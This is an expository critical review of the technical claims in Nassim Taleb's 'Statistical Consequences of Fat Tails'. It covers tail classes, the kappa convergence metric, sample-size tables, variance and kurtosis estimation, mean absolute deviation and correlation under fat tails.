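# Taleb's "Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails": its technical claims and how they hold up

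## The book, and how it sorts distributions by their tails

A probability distribution has fat tails when rare, extreme values largely determine its mean and other averages. Common examples are personal wealth, deaths in wars and pandemics, and price moves in financial markets. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2022), Nassim Nicholas Taleb argues that most standard statistical methods fail on such data because they rely on theorems that apply only to samples far larger than anyone has. According to the *Official Research Biography of Nassim Nicholas Taleb*, he spent 21 years as a derivatives trader before turning to research. He is best known for *The Black Swan*, one of the five books for general readers that make up the *Incerto*. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* is the first volume of a mathematical counterpart, the Technical Incerto, and the second is still in progress.

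The book grew out of a research project that Taleb began in 2015 with Pasquale Cirillo, Raphael Douady and others. On the project's web page, *Doing Statistics Under Fat Tails*, Taleb wrote that conventional statistics neglects fat tails, while the physicists who do work with them seldom produce estimators. Many chapters adapt journal papers, including one with Cirillo on deaths in war, one with Cirillo and Andrea Fontanari on the Gini index of inequality, and one with Douady on the share of wealth held at the top. The commentary around these chapters treats several fields, including econometrics and behavioral economics, as practically frauds. The bookseller Porchlight Books' page, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), dates the first hardcover to June 30, 2020. A revised edition followed in 2022, and *Thick Tails*, a page on an unofficial news site about Taleb, dates the third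 edition to September 2025. The electronic version is free.

### Between one observation and infinitely many

Most of introductory statistics depends on two theorems. One is the law of large numbers, which applies to independent draws from a single distribution. If the distribution has a finite mean, the sample mean (the average of the observations) approaches the population mean (the distribution's expected value) as the number of observations, n, grows.

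The central limit theorem describes the error that remains in an average of n observations. It requires the variance, which is the expected squared distance from the mean, to be finite. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, or sigma. If the variance is finite, the distribution of the error multiplied by √n approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as n grows. Analysts therefore routinely take the error of an average to be about sigma/√n, and quadruple the sample to halve it.

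Both theorems describe a limit, so an analyst can't learn from them whether fifty observations are enough or fifty million. Taleb complains that mathematical statistics deals largely with n = 1 and n = infinity, while every real sample lies in between. He uses the term "preasymptotics" for the behavior of sums and averages when n is large but finite. An average of Gaussian draws is exactly Gaussian at any n, but with fat-tailed data it can take a very large n to get close to the limit. Taleb devised a measure, kappa, to express how far away the limit is.

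This complaint is overstated as a description of the whole discipline. Bounds that hold at finite n are old, and Taleb praises Chebyshev, Markov and the rest of the Russian school for thinking in inequalities. But such bounds usually depend on an assumption about the tails. Chebyshev's inequality, for instance, is useful only if you can put a number on the variance, and that number is in doubt when the tails are fat. The complaint holds up better as a description of ordinary practice, where people apply the limit theorems without asking whether their sample is large enough for the limit to be a good approximation.

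The mean and the variance are both moments. The moment of order p of a random variable X is the expected value of X raised to the power p, and higher-order moments give more weight to extreme values. The traditional measure of tail fatness is kurtosis, which is the fourth moment about the mean divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for any Gaussian.

### Heights and fortunes

Two people picked at random will very rarely have heights that add up to 4.1 metres. If they do, the most likely explanation is that each is about 2.05 metres tall, rather than that one is 4 metres tall and the other 10 centimetres.

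Under a Gaussian, the likelihood of a pair of values falls exponentially with the sum of their squared deviations from the mean. For a fixed total, that sum is smallest when the two values are equal. If the average height is 1.75 metres and the standard deviation is 7 centimetres, two people of 2.05 metres each are about 95 million times as likely as one of 1.75 metres and one of 2.35 metres.

Taleb makes the same point with tail probabilities. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by 3 sigma with probability 0.00135, so two independent draws both do so with probability 1.8 in a million. A single draw exceeds 6 sigma with probability of about 1 in a billion. The pair of moderate surprises is some 1,850 times as probable as the one large surprise, and further out the ratio explodes: two 4-sigma events are 1.6 million times as probable as one 8-sigma event. (A footnote admits to some "fudging",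 since the proper comparison sets two large draws against one enormous draw plus one ordinary one. The picture stays the same.)

If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, Taleb puts the most likely split at about $35,999,000 and $1,000, rather than $18 million each. If wealth follows a power law with exponent α (defined below), the likelihood of a pair with fortunes x and y is proportional to (xy) raised to the power −(α+1). For a fixed total, the product xy is greatest at the even split, so the even split is the least likely combination. With α = 2, the lopsided pair is roughly 730 billion times as likely as the even split. The $1,000 is only a stand-in for whatever minimum the model allows. A more realistic curve would give the second person an ordinary household's savings, which is still a tiny fraction of the first fortune.

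The exponential distribution, whose tail falls like e^(−x), is the border between the two cases. The product of two such terms, e^(−(x+y)), depends only on the total, so every split of that total is equally likely. Taleb calls the thin-tailed side of the border Mediocristan, where extreme totals come from many contributions, and the fat-tailed side Extremistan, where they come from one.

### The ranking

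Taleb orders distributions by how much trouble their extremes cause. The classes are nested, since every power law is subexponential and every subexponential distribution has fatter tails than the Gaussian. Each row below therefore excludes the fatter-tailed classes in the rows under it.

| Class | Mark of the class | Finite moments |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Bounded outcomes (a coin toss), or a Gaussian | All |
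| Fatter than Gaussian | Kurtosis above 3, but sums soon look Gaussian | All |
| Subexponential | One term accounts for a very large sum (the lognormal) | All |
| Power law, α above 3 | Tail falls as a power of x | Orders below α |
| Power law, α above 2 and up to 3 | Same, fatter | Mean and variance, no third moment |
| Power law, α above 1 and up to 2 | Same, fatter still | Mean, no variance |
| Power law, α of 1 or less | Fattest | Not even the mean |

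A simple way to produce a distribution in the second class is to let a Gaussian's variance switch at random between a low and a high value while keeping the average variance fixed. If the two values are equally likely, the kurtosis can be at most 6, twice the Gaussian's. If the high variance occurs in only one draw in a thousand, Taleb gets the kurtosis up to 3,000. All the moments are still finite and the far tail is still Gaussian, so a huge kurtosis alone does not place a distribution lower in the table.

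Fattening the tails in this way also makes mid-sized deviations rarer, though many people expect the opposite. When the standard deviation of a Gaussian varies slightly, probability moves out of the shoulders, which lie between about 0.66 and 2.14 sigma from the mean, and into the center and the tails. A Gaussian has 68 percent of its observations within one standard deviation of the mean. Taleb puts the share at 75 to 95 percent for distributions that mimic financial markets, so a fat-tailed process looks calmer than a Gaussian one most of the time.

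The subexponential class turns the wealth example into a definition. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, non-negative draws from the same distribution. The distribution is subexponential if

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x grows.

The 2 appears because either draw can exceed x by itself, and when x is large, a sum above x almost always arises that way. With n draws, the probability that the sum exceeds x likewise nearly equals the probability that the largest draw does. Insurers have cared about this since the early twentieth century. Pooling policies protects an insurer when it would take many bad claims to ruin it, but does little when one claim is enough, so Taleb advises never to write an uncapped contract where a catastrophe is possible.

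Power laws go further. Their definition is

P(X > x) = L(x) · x^(−α),

where α is the tail exponent and L is a "slowly varying" function, one for which L(kx)/L(x) tends to 1 for any positive k. Far enough out, L hardly changes, and doubling x divides the probability by 2^α wherever one starts. In the book's illustration one person in 62.5 has more than $1 million, one in 250 more than $2 million, one in 1,000 more than $4 million. Each doubling divides the count by four, so α is 2, and the entry for $32 million, which Taleb leaves for the reader to fill in, must be one in 64,000. A Gaussian has no such regularity. Going from 2 to 4 sigma divides the probability by about 720, and going from 4 to 8 divides it by 51 billion.

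The borders at 1, 2 and 3 follow from the formula. With L constant, the density is proportional to x^(−α−1), so the moment of order p is an integral of x^(p−α−1) out to infinity, which is finite only when p is less than α. The mean (p = 1) is therefore finite only when α is above 1, and the variance (p = 2) only when α is above 2. Taleb calls the border at 3 informal. When α is between 2 and 3, both limit theorems still apply in theory, but the third and higher moments are infinite.

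The function L causes the practical difficulty. The Student T distribution, for example, is a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails. If its exponent is 3, each doubling should divide the probability by 8, but going from 2 to 4 divides it by 4.9, from 4 to 8 by 6.8, and from 20 to 40 by 7.9. The table is exact for formulas but much less so for data, because a sample may barely reach the region the exponent describes, and Taleb concedes that real processes can switch between exponents as deviations grow.

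Many authors reserve "fat tails" for power laws and use "heavy tails" for the wider subexponential class. Taleb uses "thick tails" for anything with higher kurtosis than the Gaussian, and says at the outset that "fat tails" means either extreme thickness or a power law. But a footnote in a later chapter applies "fat tails" to everything above Gaussian kurtosis. A sentence about "fat tails" in the book may therefore concern a distribution without a finite variance or one whose moments are all finite, and the reader has to check which.

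### What one extreme observation can settle

An analyst sees only draws from a distribution, never the distribution itself. Taleb calls the resulting difficulty the masquerade problem. A fat-tailed process can look thin-tailed for a long time if it doesn't produce an extreme value, but a thin-tailed process almost never produces a 20-sigma day. One such day is therefore enough to reject thin tails, which no run of quiet days can establish. Taleb's example is the Argentine stock market, where the crash of August 12, 2019 lowered the estimated tail exponent overnight, and it would take a very long calm period to raise it again.

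In a hypothetical market that is Gaussian except for a 1-in-10,000 chance each day of a devastating jump, a thousand days would pass without a jump about 90 percent of the time. An observer would need about 30,000 trading days, or 120 years, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one.

The asymmetry holds for fat-tailed distributions as a class, but not for each one. A Student T with exponent 2 exceeds ten times its scale about once in 203 draws, so the probability of seeing no such value in a thousand draws is only 0.7 percent. A record without large jumps can therefore count heavily against that particular distribution, but there is always some fat-tailed distribution with jumps rare enough to fit the record.

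"Rule out" needs care in the other direction too, since a Gaussian gives every deviation *some* probability. Taleb handles this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The occasion is the collapse in 1998 of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which at least two of its partners, Taleb recalls, excused as a "10 sigma" event. Suppose there are only two candidates, a Gaussian and a Student T with exponent 2 and the same scale. Then

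P(Gaussian | event) = P(G)·P(event | G) / [P(G)·P(event | G) + (1 − P(G))·P(event | T)].

A draw beyond 10 sigma occurs once in 1.31 × 10²³ draws under the Gaussian and once in 203 under the Student T. (The book's text misprints the Gaussian exponent as negative, but a later table has it right.) After one such draw, someone who began 99.9 percent sure of the Gaussian would give it a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which Taleb rounds to 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. To end up undecided, that person would have had to start with a doubt of no more than about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹, which is more confidence than anyone can justify in a model of markets.

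A Student T with exponent 2 has no finite standard deviation, so for that curve "10 sigma" can only mean ten units of scale. This barely affects the conclusion. A Student T with exponent 3 does have a finite standard deviation, and when it is matched to the Gaussian's, the event has a probability of about 1 in 4,770 under the Student T. The probability that the distribution is Gaussian is then 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is still negligible.

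The restriction to two candidate distributions matters more. If the fund had underestimated sigma by a factor of three, its loss was a 3.3-sigma event, with a Gaussian probability of about 1 in 2,300, which is within a factor of 12 of the probability under the Student T. So the calculation counts heavily against a Gaussian with the partners' sigma but doesn't rule out other Gaussians, including one whose variance had recently risen. Taleb replies that people discover the higher variance only after the loss, and shows by simulation that a Student T with constant scale produces monthly volatility that seems to drift. The warning is fair, but it applies in both directions, because the book also grants that a Gaussian with changing variance can describe any heavy-tailed sample after the fact. The distinction hardly mattered for the fund, because under either account the losses it faced over the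 years had fatter tails than a single fixed Gaussian.

From this, Taleb derives the rule of thumb that one should reject the Gaussian after any event beyond 4 or 5 standard deviations. Five is the better threshold. Under the same formula, again with 99.9 percent initial confidence and an exponent of 2, a 5-sigma event lowers the probability of the Gaussian to 1.5 percent, but a 4-sigma event lowers it only to 53 percent. Sample size also matters, because a true Gaussian exceeds 4 sigma on the upper side about once in 31,600 draws, and many data sets are longer than that.

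## How many observations a sample mean needs

An analyst who has rejected the Gaussian usually still wants a mean, such as the expected loss on a policy or the average death toll of a war. Fat tails make the sample mean slow to approach the population mean. In a Pareto distribution (a pure power law above some minimum value) with the exponent that matches the "80/20 rule" (20 percent of the people own 80 percent of the land), about 90 percent of draws lie below the mean. A sample with no extreme values therefore gives too low an average, while a single extreme value may make the average far too high. Only a very large sample contains extreme values in the right proportion.

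### The rate of averaging

The slowdown can be calculated exactly for stable distributions. Adding independent copies of a stable variable changes only the location and width of the distribution, not its shape. The Gaussian is the stable distribution with α = 2. The rest have power-law tails with an exponent α below 2, and sums of other power-law variables with the same exponent approach them as n grows.

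Taleb measures error by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean, ignoring sign. Unlike the standard deviation, it is finite whenever the mean is. Let M(n) be the mean absolute deviation of a sum of n independent terms. For a stable distribution with α above 1,

M(n) = n^(1/α) · M(1).

The sample mean is the sum divided by n, so its average error shrinks as n^(1/α − 1), which is n^(−1/2) for the Gaussian. Halving the error takes 4 times the data for the Gaussian, 8 times with α = 3/2, 32 times with α = 5/4 and 512 times with α = 9/8. At α = 1 the exponent is zero, and the average of a million draws is as widely spread as a single draw. When α is below 1, sample means spread out further as the sample grows. Brown and Tukey proved in *Some Distributions of Sample Means* (1946) that this happens when the tail is long enough.

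### The centre of a sum becomes Gaussian before its tails

When α is above 2, the error of the mean eventually shrinks as n^(−1/2). Chapter 7 of the book shows that how long this takes varies greatly with the distribution. The sum of three uniform draws already follows something close to a bell curve, and sums of exponential draws need somewhat more terms. Sums of Pareto draws with α = 2, the borderline case, are still visibly lopsided after a thousand terms.

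The distribution of a sum becomes Gaussian from the centre outward. Taleb cites the physicists Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Marc Potters, who found that for a sum of n terms from a power law with finite variance, the Gaussian zone reaches to about √(n log n) times the standard deviation of one term. Beyond that zone, the sum has the same tail as its largest term. The standard deviation of the sum grows as √n, so, ignoring constants, the zone extends only √(log n) standard deviations of the sum from the centre. That is 2.6 standard deviations after a thousand terms and 3.7 after a million.

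The sum of a million draws from a Student T distribution with exponent 3, a common model of stock returns, is nearly Gaussian in the center but not in the far tails. Its mean absolute deviation is within 0.03 percent of the Gaussian limit, and it exceeds two standard deviations almost exactly as often as a Gaussian would. But it exceeds five standard deviations about nine times as often.

Whether the central limit theorem has taken hold depends on what the analyst needs from it. Taleb's claim that even a million terms can't be summarized as Gaussian holds for a bank that must survive the worst sum, but not for someone who wants an ordinary confidence interval for a mean. *Central Limit Theorem in Action* (Salazar, 2020), a reader's reworking of the book, concludes that with finite variance the theorem "takes way too long to warrant its use". That conclusion needs the same qualification. With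 few terms, the Gaussian approximation becomes inaccurate much closer to the centre of the distribution. The blog Entropic Thoughts estimated the chance that the next 30 armed conflicts will kill more than 250,000 people a year at 2.5 percent with the Gaussian approximation and 4.8 percent by sampling past conflicts from Wikipedia.

### Kappa

An analyst would like one number for the speed of averaging that applies to every distribution with a finite mean. The tail exponent won't do, because it means nothing for a lognormal, and kurtosis is infinite for any power law with α of 4 or less. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, the paper behind chapter 8, proposed kappa (κ), defined by

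M(n)/M(n₀) = (n/n₀)^(1/(2 − κ)),

or, solved for kappa,

κ = 2 − log(n/n₀) / log(M(n)/M(n₀)).

Here n₀ is the number of terms at the start, usually one. For the Gaussian, M(n) grows as n^(1/2), so kappa is 0. For a stable distribution it grows as n^(1/α), so kappa is 2 − α at every n. The most M(n) can do is grow in proportion to n, in which case averaging removes no error at all and kappa is 1. (Kappa can fall below 0 for distributions with two widely separated peaks.)

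For most distributions kappa changes with n. The Student T with exponent 3 is one of the few with an exact formula:

M(n)/M(1) = (n!/nⁿ) · (1 + n + n²/2! + … + n^(n−1)/(n−1)!).

For n = 2 this is (2/4) · (1 + 2) = 1.5, compared with √2 ≈ 1.414 for the Gaussian, so kappa is 2 − log 2/log 1.5 ≈ 0.29. For n = 30 the deviation of the sum is 6.55 times that of a single term, compared with 5.48 times for the Gaussian, and kappa falls to 0.19.

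Taleb tabulated kappa for Pareto and Student T distributions with the same exponents. A selection follows, with n₀ = 1 throughout.

| α | Pareto, 2 terms | Pareto, 30 | Pareto, 100 | Student T, 2 terms | Student T, 30 | Student T, 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0 |
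| 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0 |

The Pareto averages out more slowly than the Student T at every exponent, because the Student T's bell-shaped centre dampens the fluctuations. Over two terms, a Pareto with exponent 4 has the same kappa as a Student T with exponent 2.25, so the exponent alone is a poor guide to how much data one needs. The first row also supports Taleb's criticism of Benoit Mandelbrot, the mathematician who brought stable distributions into finance and preferred them to the Pareto for describing data. After a hundred terms, a Pareto with α = 1.5 is still far from the stable distribution it is approaching, and it averages out more slowly than that distribution does.

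The lognormal, a variable whose logarithm is Gaussian, can resemble either extreme, depending on σ, the standard deviation of that logarithm. Taleb's approximate formula, which treats a sum of lognormals as another lognormal, gives a two-term kappa of about 0.03 when σ is 0.2, 0.52 when σ is 1 and 0.97 when σ is 3. All the moments are finite in each case, and kappa goes to 0 as n grows. In a sample of realistic size, though, the mean of a lognormal with a large σ is as unreliable as that of a power law with a tail exponent barely above 1. The long dispute over whether wealth is lognormal or Pareto therefore matters less than it seems for someone who only wants to average wealth data.

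### From kappa to a sample size

Taleb uses kappa to estimate how many draws from a distribution it takes for their average to be as accurate as the average of 30 Gaussian draws, when a single draw from each distribution has the same mean absolute deviation. His shortcut is 30^(1/(1 − κ)), with kappa taken over two terms. The required sample is 120 draws for a Student T with exponent 3 and 543 for a Pareto with exponent 3.

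The shortcut doesn't follow from the definition. The error of a mean shrinks as n^(1/(2 − κ) − 1), and setting that equal to 30^(−1/2) gives

n = 30^((2 − κ)/(2(1 − κ))).

Using the two-term kappa also exaggerates the number of observations needed, because kappa falls as terms are added. The exact formula for the Student T gives 44 observations instead of 120. For the Pareto, interpolating in Taleb's own table gives about 61 instead of 543. These are real increases over the baseline of 30, but too small to justify redesigning a study. Taleb's rule of thumb in the book is that any kappa above 0.15 makes the normal approximation highly unreliable, but for the average error of the mean, a kappa of 0.15 raises the requirement only from 30 observations to about 41.

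The slow decline of kappa for the Student T, as 1/log n, is not strong evidence of slow convergence either. (The paper gives the limit of κ · log n as π²/4. It should be log(π²/4), about 0.90.) For large n, M(n) is about 1.25 · √n · M(1), which grows at the Gaussian rate but is 25 percent larger. Kappa expresses that constant factor as an exponent, which shrinks as 1/log n. The exponential distribution, which Taleb considers close enough to Gaussian after a few terms, has the same 1/log n decline. Measured from 30 terms to 100, kappa for the Student T is only 0.07.

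### Matching thirty Gaussian observations

With infinite variance the penalty is no longer a fixed factor, and the numbers become very large. The book's best-known table lists how many draws from a stable distribution match 30 Gaussian ones. Its figures for the symmetric case follow from the mean absolute deviation of a symmetric stable variable, which is (2s/π) · Γ(1 − 1/α), where s is the scale parameter that sets the width of the curve and Γ is the gamma function. Setting the error of n stable draws equal to the error of 30 Gaussian draws with the same s gives

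n = [√30 · Γ(1 − 1/α) / Γ(1/2)]^(α/(α − 1)).

This formula reproduces Taleb's numbers, but it assumes equal scale parameters, which do not give equal starting errors. At α = 9/8, a single draw has 4.8 times the mean absolute deviation of a Gaussian draw. Because the outer exponent is 9, that difference multiplies the required number of observations by 1.4 million. If the starting deviations are equal, as the kappa paper requires, the gamma functions drop out and n = 30^(α/(2(α − 1))). The last column below is recalculated with this simpler formula and does not come from Taleb.

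| α | Equal scales, symmetric | Equal scales, one-tailed | Equal starting deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 7/4 | 75 | 79 | 53 |
| 3/2 | 567 | 737 | 164 |
| 11/8 | 5,027 | 8,632 | 511 |
| 5/4 | 574,634 | 1.88 million | 4,930 |
| 9/8 | 6.09 × 10¹² | 1.86 × 10¹⁴ | 4.4 million |

The book presents the number it gets from equal scales as a measure of how slowly averaging works, but that number also reflects the fat-tailed distribution's greater width before any averaging. Equal scales have some justification, since an analyst who judges a distribution's width from its middle and misses the tail is making roughly that comparison.

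Taleb's most quoted figure is that the 80/20 rule requires 10¹¹ observations where the Gaussian requires 30. In a Pareto distribution, the richest fraction p of the population owns a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the total. Setting p to 0.2 and the share to 0.8 gives α = log 5/log 4, or about 1.16, which *Pareto's 80/20 Rule and the Gaussian Distribution* (2020) also gives. The book uses values between 1.13 and 1.15, and takes the 10¹¹ from the row for α = 9/8, or 1.125. This close to 1, such small differences change the requirement greatly. With α = 1.16 and equal scales, it is 3.3 billion observations in the symmetric case and 36 billion in the one-tailed case. With equal starting deviations, it is about 212,000 for the stable distribution and, by the same kind of calculation, about 350,000 for an actual Pareto.

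So 10¹¹ is too high by a factor of several hundred thousand on the fairer comparison. The practical warning still holds, because matching 30 Gaussian observations only means cutting the error of a single draw by a factor of 5.5. For the 80/20 Pareto, the average error after 350,000 observations is still 23 percent of the mean. Reducing it to 2.3 percent would take 16 million times as many observations, or nearly 6 trillion. With data like this, a historian with a few hundred wars could not estimate the mean reliably, and even a tax office with millions of returns would get only a rough figure.

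### Stocks in place of observations

Adding a stock to an equally weighted portfolio steadies its return as adding an observation steadies an average, so Taleb also uses kappa as a guide to diversification. He puts it at about 0.2 for the S&P 500 index of large American companies, which is already a basket of stocks, and at 0.3 to 0.7 for single stocks. By the corrected formula, if kappa stays constant, an investor would need between 62 and about 1,600 such stocks to match the steadying effect of 30 Gaussian ones. Taleb uses this argument to defend spreading money evenly over all available investments, which behavioral economists have listed as a bias.

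The direction of the argument is sound, but some of its figures are doubtful. For a sum of two terms, a Student T has a kappa of 0.7 only if its exponent is about 1.4, far from the 3 that Taleb describes as common in finance. His claim that standard methods would understate the risk of a portfolio with 80/20 tails by at least eight orders of magnitude confuses the number of securities with the risk. With an exponent of 1.14 and the same starting deviation for a single stock, the mean absolute deviation of a 500-stock portfolio is about 10 times what the Gaussian rule predicts. All these figures assume that stocks move independently. Taleb concedes that their dependence makes diversification weaker still.

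### An old subject, and a circular one?

The book asserts that the speed of convergence "appears to have been ignored", but one of the old bounds for finite n measures exactly that. Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen proved it independently in the early 1940s. If F is the distribution of the standardized sum and Φ that of the Gaussian, then at every x

|F(x) − Φ(x)| ≤ C · E|X − μ|³ / (σ³√n),

where μ is the mean and C is a constant now known to be below 0.48. Taleb knew of it, since his lecture slides of 2015 print "Berry-Esseen" on the chart that ranks the tails. Work on finite samples also continues in applied statistics. Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, started from the fact that moderately heavy tails can spoil the standard t-test when observations are few, and built a replacement that treats the largest and smallest observations with extreme value theory and the rest with a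 normal approximation.

Taleb still has a case, because the Berry-Esseen bound is of limited use for fat tails and rare events. It requires a finite third moment, which a Student T with exponent 3 lacks, and the known extensions to fatter tails have slower rates. It also limits only the absolute gap between the true probability and the Gaussian one. After a million terms that limit is on the order of one in a thousand, which is too loose for a five-sigma event with a Gaussian probability of one in 3.5 million. Kappa requires only a finite mean and puts lognormals, Paretos and Student Ts on one scale. But it summarizes average error, so it doesn't describe the far tail either.

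A more serious objection is that one must know the distribution to calculate kappa. Anybody who assumes a Student T with exponent 3 gets a kappa of 0.29, and if the true exponent is 1.5, nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Taleb comes closest to answering this in Chapter 10, where he estimates kappa empirically for the S&P 500. He resamples the index's daily returns, adds them up in groups of increasing size and measures how the mean absolute deviation grows. He finds that the negative returns behave like a power law with an exponent below 3.

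That is useful evidence about this index, which has about 17,000 daily returns, but it doesn't remove the circularity. A resampled data set has a largest value, so all its moments are finite and its kappa must eventually go to zero, whatever process produced the data. The distortion over a few terms is small when the tail exponent is near 3, but when it is near 1, the extremes missing from the data account for most of the problem. Ordinary resampling also draws the days independently, while turbulent days actually come in clusters. The same chapter shows that reshuffling the returns makes long-period returns look much more Gaussian than they are.

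Kappa has had limited uptake so far. As of March 2025, the economics index EconPapers listed three citations of the published version, Taleb's *How much data do you need?* (2019). Vogel, Papalexiou and colleagues recommended a different index, L-kurtosis, in *When heavy tails disrupt statistical inference* (2025). L-kurtosis is built from L-moments, which are weighted averages of the ordered observations and are finite whenever the mean is. In their experiments, they identified ranges of L-kurtosis in which heavy tails mildly or severely disrupt the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem, even for some distributions whose ordinary moments are all finite. An analyst can calculate L-kurtosis directly from data without first choosing a distribution, which is a clear advantage over the theoretical kappa. But like Taleb's resampled returns, it can't account for extremes that are missing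 from the sample.

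## When variance, correlation and regression mislead

A sample large enough to give a usable mean may be far too small to give a usable variance. The variance is an average of squared deviations, and squaring makes fat tails fatter. Correlations and ordinary regressions also depend on squares, so they have the same problem.

### Squaring halves the exponent

If the probability that |X| exceeds x falls as x^(−α), the probability that X² exceeds y falls as y^(−α/2), because X² exceeds y exactly when |X| exceeds √y. Estimating the variance of a variable with α = 3 is therefore about as hard as estimating the mean of a variable with α = 3/2, where halving the average error takes 8 times the data. For the variance of a variable with α = 2.2, halving the error takes about 2,000 times the data. The usual error bars for a variance have no basis when α is 4 or below, because the squares have infinite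 variance.

Taleb goes too far when he concludes that nobody should use the variance or the standard deviation, even when all the moments exist. Suppose daily returns are independent draws from a Student T with exponent 3. A variance estimated from one year of 250 returns will be off by roughly 30 percent on average, compared with 7 percent for Gaussian returns. With 17,000 returns, about the length of Taleb's record for the S&P 500, the average error is about 7 percent, compared with just under 1 percent for Gaussian returns. That is a large error for 67 years of data, but many people could work with it. The errors are larger for real returns because turbulent days cluster.

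### One day's share of the fourth moment

The variance is stable only if the fourth moment is, just as the mean is stable only if the variance is. In 2009 Taleb raised the daily returns of a range of securities to the fourth power and calculated how much of the total came from the largest return. Some of his results follow.

| Security | Years of data | Share from the largest observation |
|---|---|---|
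| Silver | 46 | 0.94 |
| S&P 500 | 56 | 0.79 |
| Crude oil | 26 | 0.79 |
| Nikkei (Japanese stocks) | 23 | 0.72 |
| FTSE (British stocks) | 25 | 0.54 |
| Sugar | 48 | 0.30 |
| Yen | 38 | 0.27 |
| DAX (German stocks) | 18 | 0.20 |

The share would be about 0.008 for Gaussian data over a comparable period. An estimate of the S&P 500's kurtosis therefore depends mostly on one day in 1987.

These shares are about what one should expect if the exponent is near 3. In a long series of independent draws with α below 4, the probability that the largest fourth power makes up more than a share u of the total, for u of at least one half, is

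[sin(πα/4) / (πα/4)] · ((1 − u)/u)^(α/4).

With α = 3, a share above 0.79 has a probability of 1 in 9, and one above 0.94 has a probability of 1 in 26. Silver's figure isn't very surprising either, because it is the highest of the fifteen in Taleb's full table.

The maximum-to-sum plot uses the same idea to check whether a moment is finite. For each sample size n, it shows the largest of the first n values of |x|^p divided by their sum. If the moment of order p is finite, this ratio must go to zero as n grows. For the S&P 500 with p = 4, the ratio shows no sign of doing so after about 16,000 returns, and Taleb declares the fourth moment infinite.

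The plot shows that nobody can estimate the fourth moment from a record of this length, but it can't quite establish that the moment is infinite. If the exponent were 5, the fourth moment would be finite, but the ratio would shrink only as n^(−1/5), so a hundred times as much data would reduce it by a factor of just 2.5. Taleb himself remarks that without the 1987 crash, a lognormal, which has all its moments, might fit the data. For an analyst who wants error bars on a variance, a fourth moment that can't be estimated is as bad as an infinite one.

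### The case for mean absolute deviation

Taleb wants the mean absolute deviation to replace the standard deviation in everyday use. Part of his case is that people confuse the two. He and Dan Goldstein told investment professionals and graduate students that a stock moves by 1 percent a day on average, ignoring sign, and asked for its daily standard deviation, assuming Gaussian returns. Almost all answered 1 percent. The correct answer is 1.25 percent, since for a Gaussian the standard deviation is √(π/2) times the mean absolute deviation. For a Student T with exponent 3 the ratio is π/2, or 1.57, so the same mistake understates the standard deviation by more.

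The other part concerns accuracy. Around 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington and the statistician Ronald Fisher disagreed over which measure to prefer, and Fisher pointed out that for exactly Gaussian data the standard deviation is about 12 percent more efficient. In large samples, the efficiency of the mean absolute deviation relative to the standard deviation is

[(K − 1)/4] / [E(X²)/(E|X|)² − 1],

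where K is the kurtosis and E stands for expected value. For a Gaussian this is 1/(π − 2), or 0.876.

A little contamination makes the mean absolute deviation more efficient than the standard deviation. Taleb mixes in 1 percent of draws from a wider Gaussian and reports that outliers of 5 standard deviations make the mean absolute deviation five times as efficient. If the wider Gaussian has five times the scale, the formula gives 4.1, which still favors the mean absolute deviation. John Tukey published this result in 1960, long before Taleb's book. Peter Huber's textbook *Robust Statistics*, from which Taleb quotes the story about Fisher, uses it as an opening example. Huber shows that two draws in a thousand from a Gaussian three times as wide are enough to cancel the standard deviation's advantage. Taleb elsewhere calls robust statistics a kind of prank, although this is one of the field's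 founding arguments.

For power laws with an exponent of 4 or below, K is infinite and the mean absolute deviation is more accurate than the standard deviation in large samples. In the example of 250 daily returns with exponent 3, its average error is about 6 percent, compared with about 15 percent for the standard deviation.

The standard deviation has one advantage that Taleb passes over too quickly. Unlike mean absolute deviations, the variances of independent risks add up whatever their distributions, provided the variances are finite. Taleb replies that one can transform mean absolute deviations into something additive, but the transformation depends on the distribution, which the analyst doesn't know.

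### Correlation when extremes coincide

For two variables centered on zero, the sample correlation is

r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²).

The sample correlation, r = Σxy/√(Σx²Σy²) for variables with mean 0, always lies between −1 and 1, even when the variances are infinite, so it can look more stable than it is. For example, if 99 pairs of uncorrelated values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adding one pair in which both values are 20 raises Σxy to about 400 and each sum of squares to about 499, so r jumps from 0 to 0.80. If the added pair were 20 and −20, r would be −0.80. An extreme value in only one of the variables would have little effect on r here, because it would increase the denominator much more than the numerator.

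Taleb simulated samples of 1,000 pairs from a joint Student T distribution with exponent 2/3 and a correlation of 3/4. The sample correlations were so scattered that he judged them unusable. An exponent of 2/3 is an extreme choice, because such a variable has no mean or variance. The "correlation" of 3/4 can therefore only be a parameter, ρ, that describes the shape of the joint distribution. An analyst can still recover ρ from Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of observations and counts how often the two variables move in the same direction. For this family of distributions, tau equals (2/π)·arcsin(ρ), or 0.54 when ρ is 3/4. A thousand observations are enough to estimate tau to within a few hundredths, however fat the tails are.

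That relationship holds for elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses. When asset returns follow such a distribution, a single matrix of variances and covariances (or of similar scale parameters, if the variances are infinite) describes how all the assets move together. All portfolios then have return distributions of the same shape, which differ only in location and width. This is one of the standard justifications for choosing portfolios by mean and variance alone.

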